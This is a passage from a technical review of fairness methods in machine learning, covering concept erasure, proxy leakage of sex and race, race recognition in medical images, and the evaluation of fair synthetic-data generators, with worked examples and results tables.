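They suggest that the attributes' correlation with age may be partly responsible. If one study contained mostly old mice, for example, any representation that predicts age well would also help identify the study. Such a correlation cannot explain the leakage in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets.

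*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports exploratory experiments on chest X-rays, in which demographic information could be recovered from an ordinary diagnostic model with an AUC of 0.961. Training against several adversaries at once gave mixed results, reducing the AUC to between 0.521 and 0.771, depending on the setting.

### Removal that largely withstood fresh classifiers

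*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described hiding an attribute from nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem. Two methods from 2026 have come closer to solving it on tweets from the same DIAL collection. Both directly penalise statistical dependence between the representation and the group instead of using an adversary. They start from representations produced by BERT, a pretrained language model, so their figures are not directly comparable with Elazar and Goldberg's.

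In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) brought the recovery of race close to the base rate. The best earlier methods they tested stayed 9 to 13 points above it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested their method with several types of newly trained classifier.

| Fresh classifier | Race, mention data | Race, sentiment data |
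|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Base rate | 50.1% | 63.1% |

On the sentiment data, no classifier did more than a point better than always guessing the larger group. On the mention data, race still leaked, and the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar tweets, detected more of this leakage than the neural network did. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for their main comparisons, judged by task accuracy minus leakage, so a typical run may leak more.

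### A test for generated data

These experiments suggest how to test the output of a fair generator. The right samples depend on what the method produces.

| Output | Train fresh classifiers on | Test them on |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records or representations of real people | Outputs for people the method has not seen | Outputs for other unseen people |
| Synthetic records with a group label | One batch of synthetic records | A separately generated batch |
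| Synthetic records without a group label | Real records | Synthetic records |

In the first case, each person's records should all be in the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising individuals. The last case, which includes FADE, allows only a weaker comparison, between the new classifiers' confidence and the frozen classifier's.

The set of classifiers should include the architecture used for debiasing and several unrelated types, such as boosted trees, a support vector machine and nearest neighbours, each with several settings or random starts. One type of classifier can miss information that another finds. In one trial by Akbari and colleagues, neural networks could do no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. The networks also reached about 80% after the researchers compressed the representation to fewer dimensions,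 which showed that they had failed to learn information that was already there.

Researchers should report the most successful classifier's result, but they should choose that classifier on separate validation data, because picking the highest test score can exaggerate leakage. If ten classifiers guessed at random on 1,000 test records from two equal groups, each accuracy score would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of ten independent scores would average about 52.4%, even with no leakage.

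The usual baseline, either the share of the largest group or a balanced accuracy of 50%, can be too low if the recipient of the data also gets the outcome label. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so guessing "man" for every high earner and "woman" for everyone else gives a balanced accuracy of (0.31 + 0.89) / 2 = 60%. If a generator preserves this income gap, only a balanced accuracy above 60% shows that the other columns add information about sex. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing on data where group and outcome are unrelated.

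The same classifiers should first be able to recover the group from the original data. Otherwise, their failure on the debiased data is not evidence that debiasing worked. Evaluations should also measure how useful the debiased data are for the actual task. In the X-ray experiments, a model that gave every patient the same output hid demographics perfectly but was useless for diagnosis.

If every classifier stays at the base rate, then these classifiers, with this much training data, found no leak large enough to detect in a test set of this size. That is useful evidence, but it is only a lower bound on leakage. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty about attacks that infer hidden data, since nobody knows how close a given attack comes to the best possible one. They also ask whether the average or the worst case matters more.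 A researcher should therefore also check accuracy among the most confident predictions, where a few recognisable people would show up.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence between representation and race without a classifier, by checking whether the measured link was stronger than after shuffling the race labels. The result depended on sample size. In 20 separate samples of the mention data, the test detected dependence in none with 1,000 tweets per sample and in 13 with 5,000.

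## When the classifier has learned the proxy instead of the group

Suppose a loan applicant's employment history lists "nurse". A bank that never sees the applicant's gender can infer that she is probably a woman, but removing her employment history would make the bank worse at judging whether she will repay. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain *redundant encoding*, in which other features together reveal a sensitive attribute that no single column records.

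An entropy penalty treats "nurse" like any other sign of gender. Suppose the group classifier is a logistic regression that gives equal weight to "nurse" and to the title "Ms". Guidance changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it pushes equally against both. The weight reflects how well a feature predicts gender, and the entropy formula doesn't account for whether the feature matters for repayment. FADE's label guidance can restore the profession if the profession predicts the label. But if the label records the past decisions of a bank that used to refuse women, the title also predicts the label, so label guidance can restore the title too.

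### Why a group classifier uses features it does not need

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that the classifier can still rely on profession even when the data also contain a clear signal of gender.

They assume a fixed representation made up of gender features, which would change if the person's gender changed, and separate task features, such as profession, which would not. A linear classifier can identify everyone's gender from the gender features alone, so using profession cannot improve its accuracy. They train the group classifier to maximise its *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest record. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on such data if training continues indefinitely.

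Their lemma concerns the records nearest the boundary of a classifier that uses only the gender features. If profession also separates the men from the women among these few records, the maximum-margin classifier gives profession some weight. An invented dataset with one gender feature and one profession feature shows why.

| | Profession feature | Gender feature | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, both features |
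|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male mechanics | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female mechanics | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male nurses | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

The proof starts from the classifier that uses only gender. Its nearest records are the female nurses and male mechanics, at a distance of 1. Tilting the boundary by a small angle θ makes the classifier use profession a little as well. For the nearest records, profession and gender indicate the same class, and their distance becomes cos θ + sin θ. This is about 1 + θ − θ²/2, so a small enough tilt always moves them further from the boundary. The female mechanics and male nurses move closer, but they started further away than the nearest records, and a small enough tilt keeps them further away. The smallest distance therefore grows, so the original classifier did not have the maximum margin.

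In this dataset, the best tilt is 45 degrees, which gives the two features equal weight. Both classifiers identify everyone's gender correctly, so we can't tell from their accuracy that one of them relies on the profession. The number of people in each row does not affect the best tilt, because the margin depends only on where the nearest records lie. So reweighting the records would not stop a maximum-margin classifier from using the profession.

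### Two ways removal fails

Kumar and colleagues derive a case in which *iterative null-space projection* (INLP) fails. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction the classifier uses from every representation, and repeats. In the invented dataset, the classifier's score is the sum of the two features, so the first round changes each record to make that sum zero.

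| | Profession before | Profession after | Gender before | Gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Male mechanics | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Female mechanics | −1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

Before the removal, a classifier that recognised nurses by the profession feature treated male and female nurses alike. Now male nurses score 2 and female nurses score 0, the same as male mechanics. Trying to remove gender has made a fair classifier unfair and destroyed useful information, while the gender of female mechanics and male nurses is still obvious. A second round would delete the only remaining direction and leave nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the representations shrink with each effective round and that enough rounds can erase them.

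Adversarial debiasing can fail to remove group features. Here the encoder combines profession and gender into a single number, which the profession classifier and the group classifier share. The ideal encoder would output the profession alone. In another invented dataset, the people nearest to the profession classifier's boundary are female nurses, with both features at 1, and male mechanics, with both at −1. The ideal encoder puts them at a distance of 1 from the boundary. An encoder that outputs 0.9 × profession + 0.44 × gender puts them at 1.34, so adding gender increases the profession classifier's margin. As long as nobody's output changes sign, a group classifier that divides people at zero makes the same guesses with either encoder, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the added gender information.

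Under stricter assumptions about how strongly the features are correlated, Kumar and colleagues prove that the mixed encoder also does better on the combined adversarial objective. Training then moves away from the ideal encoder even if it starts there. The result about equal accuracy requires a group classifier with one fixed threshold, and a more flexible classifier could also use the size of the number.

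### Experiments on text

Real networks do not meet these assumptions exactly, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on four text datasets. One is Multi-NLI, which contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never", and the attribute to remove is the presence of these words. Two others come from the tweet collections that Elazar and Goldberg used. The fourth is synthetic. Its task is to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the attribute to remove is sentence length.

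To test INLP, they first trained task classifiers that could not have learned to use the attribute, for example on tweets by women only. Removing the attribute should leave such a classifier unchanged. They then applied INLP with data in which the task label and the attribute were correlated to varying degrees.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to remove | Task accuracy after INLP, correlated data |
|---|---|---|---|
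| Multi-NLI | Contradiction | Negation words | about 50% |
| Tweets | Mention of a user | Gender | below 60% |
| Tweets | Sentiment | Race | below 60% |
| Synthetic | Number words | Sentence length | about 50% |

All four tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Task accuracy collapsed because the group classifier was predicting the attribute from task features, which INLP then deleted. On representations without the attribute, the group classifier scored about 50% when task and attribute were uncorrelated, as it should, but its accuracy rose with the correlation. Retraining the task classifier after every round reduced the damage, though task accuracy still fell by more than 20% at high correlations.

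Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to fall, a common safeguard, can leave the task classifier more dependent on the attribute it is supposed to ignore. In one synthetic test, that attribute was sentence length, and its label agreed with the task label for 80% of the sentences. When accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger change than before INLP began.

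Kumar and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on the records that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. Their *spuriousness score* is the relative difference in accuracy on these records between the debiased classifier and one that does not use the attribute, so the ideal score is zero. They tried several adversarial weights and chose the one that removed the attribute best. On Multi-NLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. On the tweets, it was not significantly better than ordinary training.

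In the synthetic experiments, neither ordinary nor adversarial training made the model rely on sentence length when the labels were clean. When the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the labels, adversarial training made the model rely on length, but ordinary training did not. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced this reliance.

Kumar and colleagues also dispute Elazar and Goldberg's standard of failure. They consider a successful fresh classifier insufficient evidence that removal has failed, because the task classifier may not use the information that remains in the representation. Their objection holds for a lender that wants fair decisions and keeps the representation to itself. But someone who publishes data should care whether the information is present at all, because the recipients can train any classifier they like.

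### What carries over to entropy guidance

Kumar and colleagues did not study generators or the uniform target, so applying their results to FADE is an inference. The lemma's main consequence should still hold, because FADE's group classifier learns to predict sex from data in which sex is correlated with income, occupation and much else. Features that matter for the task therefore help predict sex, so the classifier is likely to use them, and guidance changes whatever features the classifier uses.

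With a linear classifier, and without the diffusion model's pull towards realistic records, guidance would give exactly the same values on the first invented dataset as the first round of INLP. It would move each record along the direction of the classifier's weights until the output was 0.5. The entropy would then be maximal for all four kinds of people. If the four are equally common, a newly trained classifier could still be right 75% of the time by identifying female mechanics and male nurses and guessing the rest.

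The assumption that clean gender features identify everyone's gender does not hold for the Adult dataset once the sex column is removed. This makes the problem worse, because correlated features then improve the classifier's accuracy and not only its margin. A matching lemma holds for the task classifier, which can give weight to gender features even when the task features are sufficient. This is another way FADE's label guidance could restore signs of sex.

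Other parts of the theory do not transfer. INLP can erase everything over repeated rounds, but FADE's frozen classifier rules those rounds out. The theorem about adversarial encoders assumes that the encoder and both classifiers train together, which Lin and colleagues avoid. Its claim about equal accuracy does not extend to equal entropy, because entropy depends on how far a score is from zero and not only on its sign. FADE's classifiers also need not be linear, and the diffusion model limits unrealistic changes. The small loss of accuracy on Adult suggests that guidance did limited damage to useful features there.

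### Five ways a proxy survives maximal entropy

Even when guidance succeeds completely and the group classifier outputs 0.5 for every record, a proxy can remain for any of the following reasons.

- The classifier never saw the feature. A lender might train it on the numerical columns of an application form and then release the free-text "purpose of loan" as well. An entry such as "fertility treatment for my husband and me" gives away what the numbers hide.
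- The classifier saw each feature but could not combine them. Part-time work might suggest a woman among people in their thirties and suggest nothing among students. A model that adds up a separate contribution from each column cannot represent this, and in the exclusive-or example it misses the group entirely. Vital signs may be a real case, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from these measurements alone.
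- The proxy is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants attended a women's college. With equal groups, learning this feature can lower the classifier's average loss by at most 0.002 bits, so a classifier trained to stay simple may ignore it. Guidance then has no reason to change it.
- The link between feature and group differs where people use the data. Suppose 30% of both men and women work night shifts in the training population, so the classifier rightly ignores night work. If 40% of men and 5% of women do so in another country, a night worker there is a man with a probability of 89%.
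- The outcome label carries group information. If the label is a diagnosis and one of its values is prostate cancer, the label reveals the patient's sex whatever happens to the features. Features that predict the diagnosis then also predict sex, much as object class predicted colour in CIFAR-10S.

Retraining the classifier during debiasing can help with the first three only if the classifier receives the missing columns, is flexible enough and sees enough examples. Retraining does not help with the other two, because a change of population requires data from the new population, and an informative label requires a decision about how much group information is acceptable.

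### Race in medical images

In medical images, it can be hard even to identify the proxy. Radiologists generally believe they cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUC for recognising Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 when the test images came from a different dataset. The networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

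The researchers then tested the obvious explanations, such as differences in body build or disease, by predicting race from those alone.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |

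A group classifier that saw only a patient's age, sex, diagnoses and build would therefore be fairly uncertain about race, even though the image reveals it. The information is also spread across the image. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Networks also did well on images filtered to keep only coarse structure or only fine detail, although the radiologists on the team could not recognise some of the fine-detail images as X-rays. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, a little information remained.

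Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing race from medical images could be impossible, and they recommend checking each model's performance by race instead. A model they trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that disease may matter more than the table implies. They do not discuss this drop in the main text, and a smaller training set could also explain it.

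Later studies have found some of the proxies. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, cites work in which the distribution of grey levels alone was enough to identify race, without any anatomy, and other work which found that the patient's position during the X-ray contributed heavily. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) also points to how staff take the images, and reports that correcting for these factors reduces underdiagnosis. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still predict race from heart scans after the researchers had removed the heart from the image. The networks relied mostly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts.

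*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological causes. That is hard to reconcile with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that prediction also worked within a single hospital and with a single type of equipment. But imaging practice can vary between patients in the same hospital, so both may be partly right. If the proxy is a technical setting, standardising it would do little harm to diagnosis, but if it is part of the anatomy, removing it may also remove signs of disease.

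A model can encode group information without using it to make predictions. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes earlier research in which diagnostic models encoded race about as much as a model trained on ordinary photos. The diagnostic models had probably learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

Unequal errors can still occur when developers remove explicit references to race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) evaluated 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None ranked patients significantly better for one race than another, as measured by AUC, but the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in 259 of the models at one hospital and 140 at the other. The median difference between races was 0.102 for models pretrained on reports that named the patient's race, sex and age band, and 0.092 when the reports omitted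 these terms. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not help either. The median difference was 0.096, compared with 0.089 for the natural mix.

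## Fair tables without a group classifier: independence penalties and causal edits

A generator guided by a group classifier can remove only the group information that the classifier uses. Several newer generators of synthetic tables avoid some of this limitation by working without a group classifier, but most are designed for a goal other than hiding the group.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt criterion

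The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) measures whether people with similar records also tend to belong to the same group. For every pair of people, it compares how similar their features are, stored in a matrix K, with whether they share a group, stored in a matrix L:

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of people, and H subtracts the row and column averages. The result is close to zero if pairs from the same group are no more alike than pairs from different groups.

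HSIC can detect different relationships depending on how it measures similarity. In the exclusive-or data, a person is a woman if exactly one of two features is "yes", and a logistic regression predicts the group no better than chance. With "yes" coded as ½ and "no" as −½, one measure of similarity multiplies two people's values for each feature and adds the products. The Gaussian measure is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the two people's records.

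| Features of the two people | Same group? | Product measure | Gaussian measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both different | Yes | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| One different | No | 0 | 0.37 |

The first two kinds of pair are equally common, so the average similarity within a group is 0 by the product measure, the same as for mixed pairs. By the Gaussian measure it is 0.57, compared with 0.37 for mixed pairs, so HSIC detects the dependence that the logistic regression missed. With a Gaussian measure and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if record and group are independent. In a real sample it is an average over all pairs, so a proxy that 20 of 10,000 people share hardly affects it.

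Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, build on this criterion in a generator called FLIP. A decoder turns the encoder's representations back into records, and a diffusion model learns to produce new representations. The encoder and decoder first learn to reproduce the data well. A second phase of training then minimises

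(distance from the first-phase representations) − λ · (similarity of men's and women's activation patterns)

The activations are the numbers that the network's neurons output. FLIP does not compute HSIC between record and group. It uses a normalised relative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), to compare the two groups with each other. If each row of A holds one man's activations and each row of B one woman's, then, leaving out the centring,

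CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖)

A CKA of 1 means that the neurons vary together in the same way in both groups, which does not guarantee independence. If two neurons always output 3 and 1 for men and −3 and −1 for women, CKA is 1 because squaring removes the sign, yet the sign of either neuron reveals the group. CKA would also be 1 if the outputs for women were 6 and 2. The evidence for FLIP therefore has to come from tests of its output.

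Hyrup and colleagues measured the balanced error rate for predicting sex from the generated records. A generator can pass this test by assigning groups at random while leaving every proxy intact, as happened with the random sex column in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Hyrup and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which uses a classifier to infer each record's group from its features, sorts the records into two clusters, and checks how evenly the inferred groups are spread across the clusters. The table shows changes relative to real data, averaged over four census datasets, including Adult, for the versions with no or negligible privacy protection.

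| Generator | Balanced error rate | Cluster balance | AUC for the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFairGAN | +7% | −9% | −5% |
| TabularARGN | +14% | +7% | −6% |
| PreFair | +26% | +19% | −13% |
| FLDGM | +49% | −66% | −31% |
| FLIP | +67% | +27% | −10% |

FLIP did best on both fairness measures. TabFairGAN and FLDGM raised the error rate but worsened the cluster balance, so some of their apparent success probably came from random assignment. FLIP kept its lead in the error rate when Hyrup and colleagues trained it under differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record can change the output much.

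We cannot tell from the percentages alone how close FLIP came to hiding sex. A 67% rise would take an error rate of 0.30 to 0.50, which is chance. Xu and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.154 on real Adult records, and the same rise would take that only to 0.26.

FLIP has no designated outcome and tries to separate sex from every other column. On Adult, it reduced the difference between the sexes in predicted marital status, relationship, age and working hours more than most of the other generators. However, it cannot exempt a column that a lender has good reason to use. It also produces records of men labelled "wife", and Hyrup and colleagues suggest that removing columns so closely tied to sex may be the user's responsibility.

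### FairDiffuseVQVAE and FairTabDDPM

FairDiffuseVQVAE, Nagesh and colleagues' diffusion method, takes the group as an input. An autoencoder first learns to describe records with a set of 1,024 codes. To generate a record, the method picks codes at random, decodes them into a rough draft, and uses a diffusion model to refine the draft into a record for a person of a given group. It chooses each group half the time, which Nagesh and colleagues say ensures demographic parity "by construction".

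Drawing equal numbers of men and women changes each group's share of the data, but not how often each group has a favourable outcome. A perfect model of the Adult dataset would therefore still reproduce the income gap between the sexes. Nagesh and colleagues measure this gap as the difference between the groups' average predictions, a formula that does not include the groups' shares.

They add that guidance pulls the two groups' distributions together. At each step, the guided estimate is

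D₀ + w · (Dₛ − D₀)

where Dₛ is the diffusion model's estimate for group s, and D₀ is its estimate without a group. A weight w above 1 makes records more typical of their group, which is the opposite of what parity requires. At w = 1, the value in their experiments, the formula reduces to Dₛ and there is no extra guidance. A weight below 1 would blur the groups, but they define w as at least 1.

The main comparison is with FairTabDDPM, which Yang, Yu and colleagues presented in *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024). It is designed to balance the joint distribution of label and group, so that high earners, for example, include as many women as men. This resembles reweighting more than the uniform target, because balancing label and group does not require hiding anyone's group. Yang and colleagues report improvements of over 10% on fairness ratios compared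 with existing methods.

The next table uses Nagesh and colleagues' figures for Adult, Bank and COMPAS. The *equalised odds ratio*, like the demographic parity ratio, divides the lower of the two groups' rates by the higher. It does this separately for true-positive and false-positive rates and takes the smaller ratio. TabDDPM is a diffusion model without a fairness component, and FairCB resamples real records.

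| Method | Parity ratio, Adult | Parity ratio, mean | Equalised odds ratio, mean | AUC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.343 | 0.856 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.543 | 0.479 | 0.343 | 0.852 |
| FairCB | 0.286 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.864 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.708 |

FairDiffuseVQVAE has the highest mean parity and equalised odds ratios, but its AUC is about 15 points lower than that of the best generators that ignore fairness. Nagesh and colleagues report that its parity ratio is 47% higher than FairTabDDPM's and its equalised odds ratio 100% higher. Both figures are doubtful, because some of FairTabDDPM's results are identical to TabDDPM's. The equalised odds ratios match to three decimals on all three datasets, as do the parity ratios and AUC on Bank and COMPAS. The two models' errors in reproducing single columns differ widely, so the matching results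 are probably a copying error. On Adult, where the two models' parity ratios differ, FairTabDDPM's is slightly higher than FairDiffuseVQVAE's, and its AUC is 0.893, compared with 0.826 for FairDiffuseVQVAE.

On Bank, FairCB also had higher ratios than FairDiffuseVQVAE and an AUC of 0.907 against 0.689, although many of FairCB's records nearly duplicate real ones. FairDiffuseVQVAE's results depend heavily on the random seed. The standard deviation of its parity ratio over three runs ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 across datasets.

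Weak prediction may explain much of the fairness gain. On COMPAS, the parity ratio was 0.885 but the AUC was only 0.61, and a model that can barely tell likely reoffenders from others tends to treat the groups alike. FairDiffuseVQVAE's reported error for relationships between pairs of columns does not fit this explanation. It is the smallest of any method (0.034), even though its error for single columns is the largest (0.194) and every other method has a larger error for pairs than for single columns. If FairDiffuseVQVAE preserved those relationships so well, the link between sex and income should have survived too.

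Nagesh and colleagues did not test whether the records reveal the group. The records probably do, because the diffusion model generates each one to suit a particular group.

### Cutting links in a causal graph

*DECAF* (2021) describes a GAN that generates a record one column at a time, following a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The columns with arrows into a given column are its *parents*. Each column has its own small network, which sees only the parents' values and some random noise. The probability of a whole record is therefore

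P(record) = P(column 1 | its parents) · P(column 2 | its parents) · …

DECAF cuts an arrow by replacing an input to one of the trained networks, without changing the networks. If the user cuts the arrow from sex to income, the income network receives a value for sex drawn at random from the population instead of the one in the record.

The value substituted for ethnicity affects how accurate the generated data are. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in the *Supplementary Material for “DECAF”*, added unfair refusals of one ethnic group to a credit dataset and then tried two ways of removing the bias. Replacing each applicant's ethnicity with a random value ended the link between ethnicity and refusal but spread the refusals over everyone. Treating every applicant as a member of the favoured group removed the bias equally well and gave more accurate data.

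The user can choose among three rules for which arrows to cut. Below are the arrows into income that each rule removes on Adult, along with van Breugel and colleagues' results for a classifier trained on the synthetic records.

| Rule | Cuts the arrows into income from | AUC | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | – | 0.781 | 0.198 |
| Unawareness | Sex | 0.765 | 0.054 |
| Conditional fairness | Sex, marital status, relationship | 0.769 | 0.039 |
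| Demographic parity | These three and occupation, hours, work class, education | 0.672 | 0.001 |

Conditional fairness requires someone to decide which proxies are legitimate. Van Breugel and colleagues illustrate this with two causal paths that have a similar structure. Education affects a person's CV and therefore their job prospects, which they consider fair. Race affects where a person lives, so a lender that refuses certain postcodes discriminates by race. Which path is acceptable cannot be determined from the data. For the Adult dataset, they chose to treat occupation as a legitimate proxy, but another team might regard the exclusion of women from some occupations as part of the problem.

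All these cuts remove arrows into the outcome. The arrows from sex to relationship and occupation remain, and so do the proxies. A group classifier should therefore recognise sex in DECAF's records about as well as in the original data, except for whatever it learned from income.

*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* reproduced most of DECAF's data quality figures on Adult, but its fairness figures were not numerically comparable with the originals, and it could not reproduce the credit experiment. The researchers had to rewrite or add large parts of the code. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, DECAF also did little to reduce the equalised odds gap on Adult.

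### The same cuts in other generators

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied the three rules to nine generators in 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS. Some were causal GANs like DECAF, and in others a small diffusion model generates each column from its parents. The rest were based on *marginals*, counts of how often pairs of values occur together. These generators build their own graph without arrows from the pairs they select to count. To apply a cut, the researchers stopped the generator from counting any pair that would complete a forbidden path between group and outcome.

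They trained a classifier on each synthetic table and tested it on real records. With the conditional fairness rule, the average parity gap over the two datasets was 0.099 for causal diffusion, 0.128 for causal GANs and 0.152 for marginals. The results for Adult show the downsides of reducing the gap.

| Generator family | No cut: gap | No cut: AUC | Conditional: gap | Conditional: AUC | Parity: gap | Parity: AUC |
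|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diffusion | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.025 | 0.493 |
| Causal GANs | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.018 | 0.535 |
| Marginals | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.640 |

Golob and colleagues call causal diffusion's releases the fairest, but under the parity rule its classifier predicts income no better than chance. They excluded runs in which the uncut data gave an AUC of 0.6 or less, so that a failed generator could not pass as fair, but they did not apply the same filter after the cut. On Adult, the marginals-based generators keep a larger gap but also most of their predictive value. Cutting an arrow lowers AUC about 2.5 times as much as excluding a pair, partly because a causal network has to respond to combinations of parents it has not seen in training, whereas the marginals-based generators never learn the excluded relationship.

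The experiments also cast doubt on DECAF's result for the unawareness rule. In van Breugel and colleagues' table, cutting only the direct arrow from sex to income reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.054. In Golob and colleagues' runs on Adult, the direct cut reduced the gap only from 0.164 to 0.144 for causal GANs and made no difference for causal diffusion. One would expect a gap to remain if marital status and relationship still carry the group information, but the two teams also used different graphs and protected different attributes.

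Golob and colleagues use marginals-based synthetic data to compare their cuts with corrections that a recipient of the data could make later. Under the weaker of two privacy settings, the parity rule left a gap of 0.006 on Adult, compared with 0.085 for reweighting and 0.015 for the best method that adjusts a finished classifier's predictions. On COMPAS, adjusting predictions left a smaller gap than the parity rule, 0.023 against 0.148. Every method's accuracy was within about a point of always predicting the more common outcome, so these gaps are weak evidence about useful classifiers.

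Their main argument for cutting inside the generator is that the correction is built into the table, so no recipient can leave it out. This holds only for the outcome the publisher had in mind. Someone who uses the same table to predict occupation will find its link with sex intact. Golob and colleagues' fidelity figures support this, since the conditional cut changed the average error for pairs of columns by only 0.001 and the parity cut by 0.004. The changes are this small because the cuts leave nearly all the group information in the data.

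### When the graph is wrong

Golob and colleagues drew the causal graphs by hand and kept them fixed, so their experiments do not show how a mistaken graph would affect the results. Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on the credit data by removing up to 12 arrows at random, adding up to 25 or reversing up to 10, with ten runs for each setting. Only removing arrows lowered the quality of the data, and debiasing worked in every setting.

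The test was mild, because the researchers had put the bias into the direct arrow between ethnicity and approval. If a random error deletes that arrow, the generator cannot learn the bias. They also barred any new arrow between ethnicity and a column that leads to approval, to keep indirect bias constant.

A missing arrow does more harm when the bias runs through a proxy. Suppose 70% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in a district where a bank approves loans, and the graph has no arrow from ethnicity to postcode. The parity rule therefore leaves the arrow from postcode to approval in place. The generator assigns postcodes without regard to ethnicity, so both groups have the same approval rate in the synthetic table. But a model trained on the table learns to approve by postcode, and among real applicants it approves 70% of one group and 20% of the other. Checking the synthetic records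 alone would not expose the error.

### Equal fidelity to every group

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, define fairness without trying to remove anything. They assume that the real data are sound and ask whether the synthetic data serve every group equally well. In its simplest form, the criterion is

distance(synthetic men, real men) = distance(synthetic women, real women)

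A perfect copy of the data satisfies this condition because the distance is zero for everyone. Real generators make errors, which can mainly affect one group. Andrey and colleagues tested marginals-based and similar generators on nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten times as many White as Black people. The table gives the average error for pairs of columns, multiplied by 100, for two of the generators at a moderate level of privacy.

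| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 7.0 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

With a single model, the error for Black people was two to four times as large. Experiments on artificial data suggested that this happens because estimates for a small group are less precise and because a model that suits one group's data may be too simple for another's. Training a separate model for each group reduced the errors but did not always make the data more useful. Training income classifiers on MST's records instead of real ones lowered the AUC for Black men by 8 points with the single model and by 16 with separate models.

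Equal fidelity conflicts with hiding group membership. Suppose two thirds of a population are men, and a feature is "yes" for 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The error is the difference between the real and synthetic shares of "yes".

| Synthetic data | "Yes", men | "Yes", women | Error, men | Error, women | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 bits |
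| Both at the population average | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both halfway between the groups | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The faithful copy reproduces both groups equally well and reveals as much about sex as the real data. If a generator hides the group by giving everyone the population average, the error for women is twice the error for men, because the average lies closer to the larger group. Placing both groups halfway between their real values satisfies the equation because it misrepresents them equally. If the synthetic groups are identical, the two errors add up to at least 0.60, the real difference between the groups.

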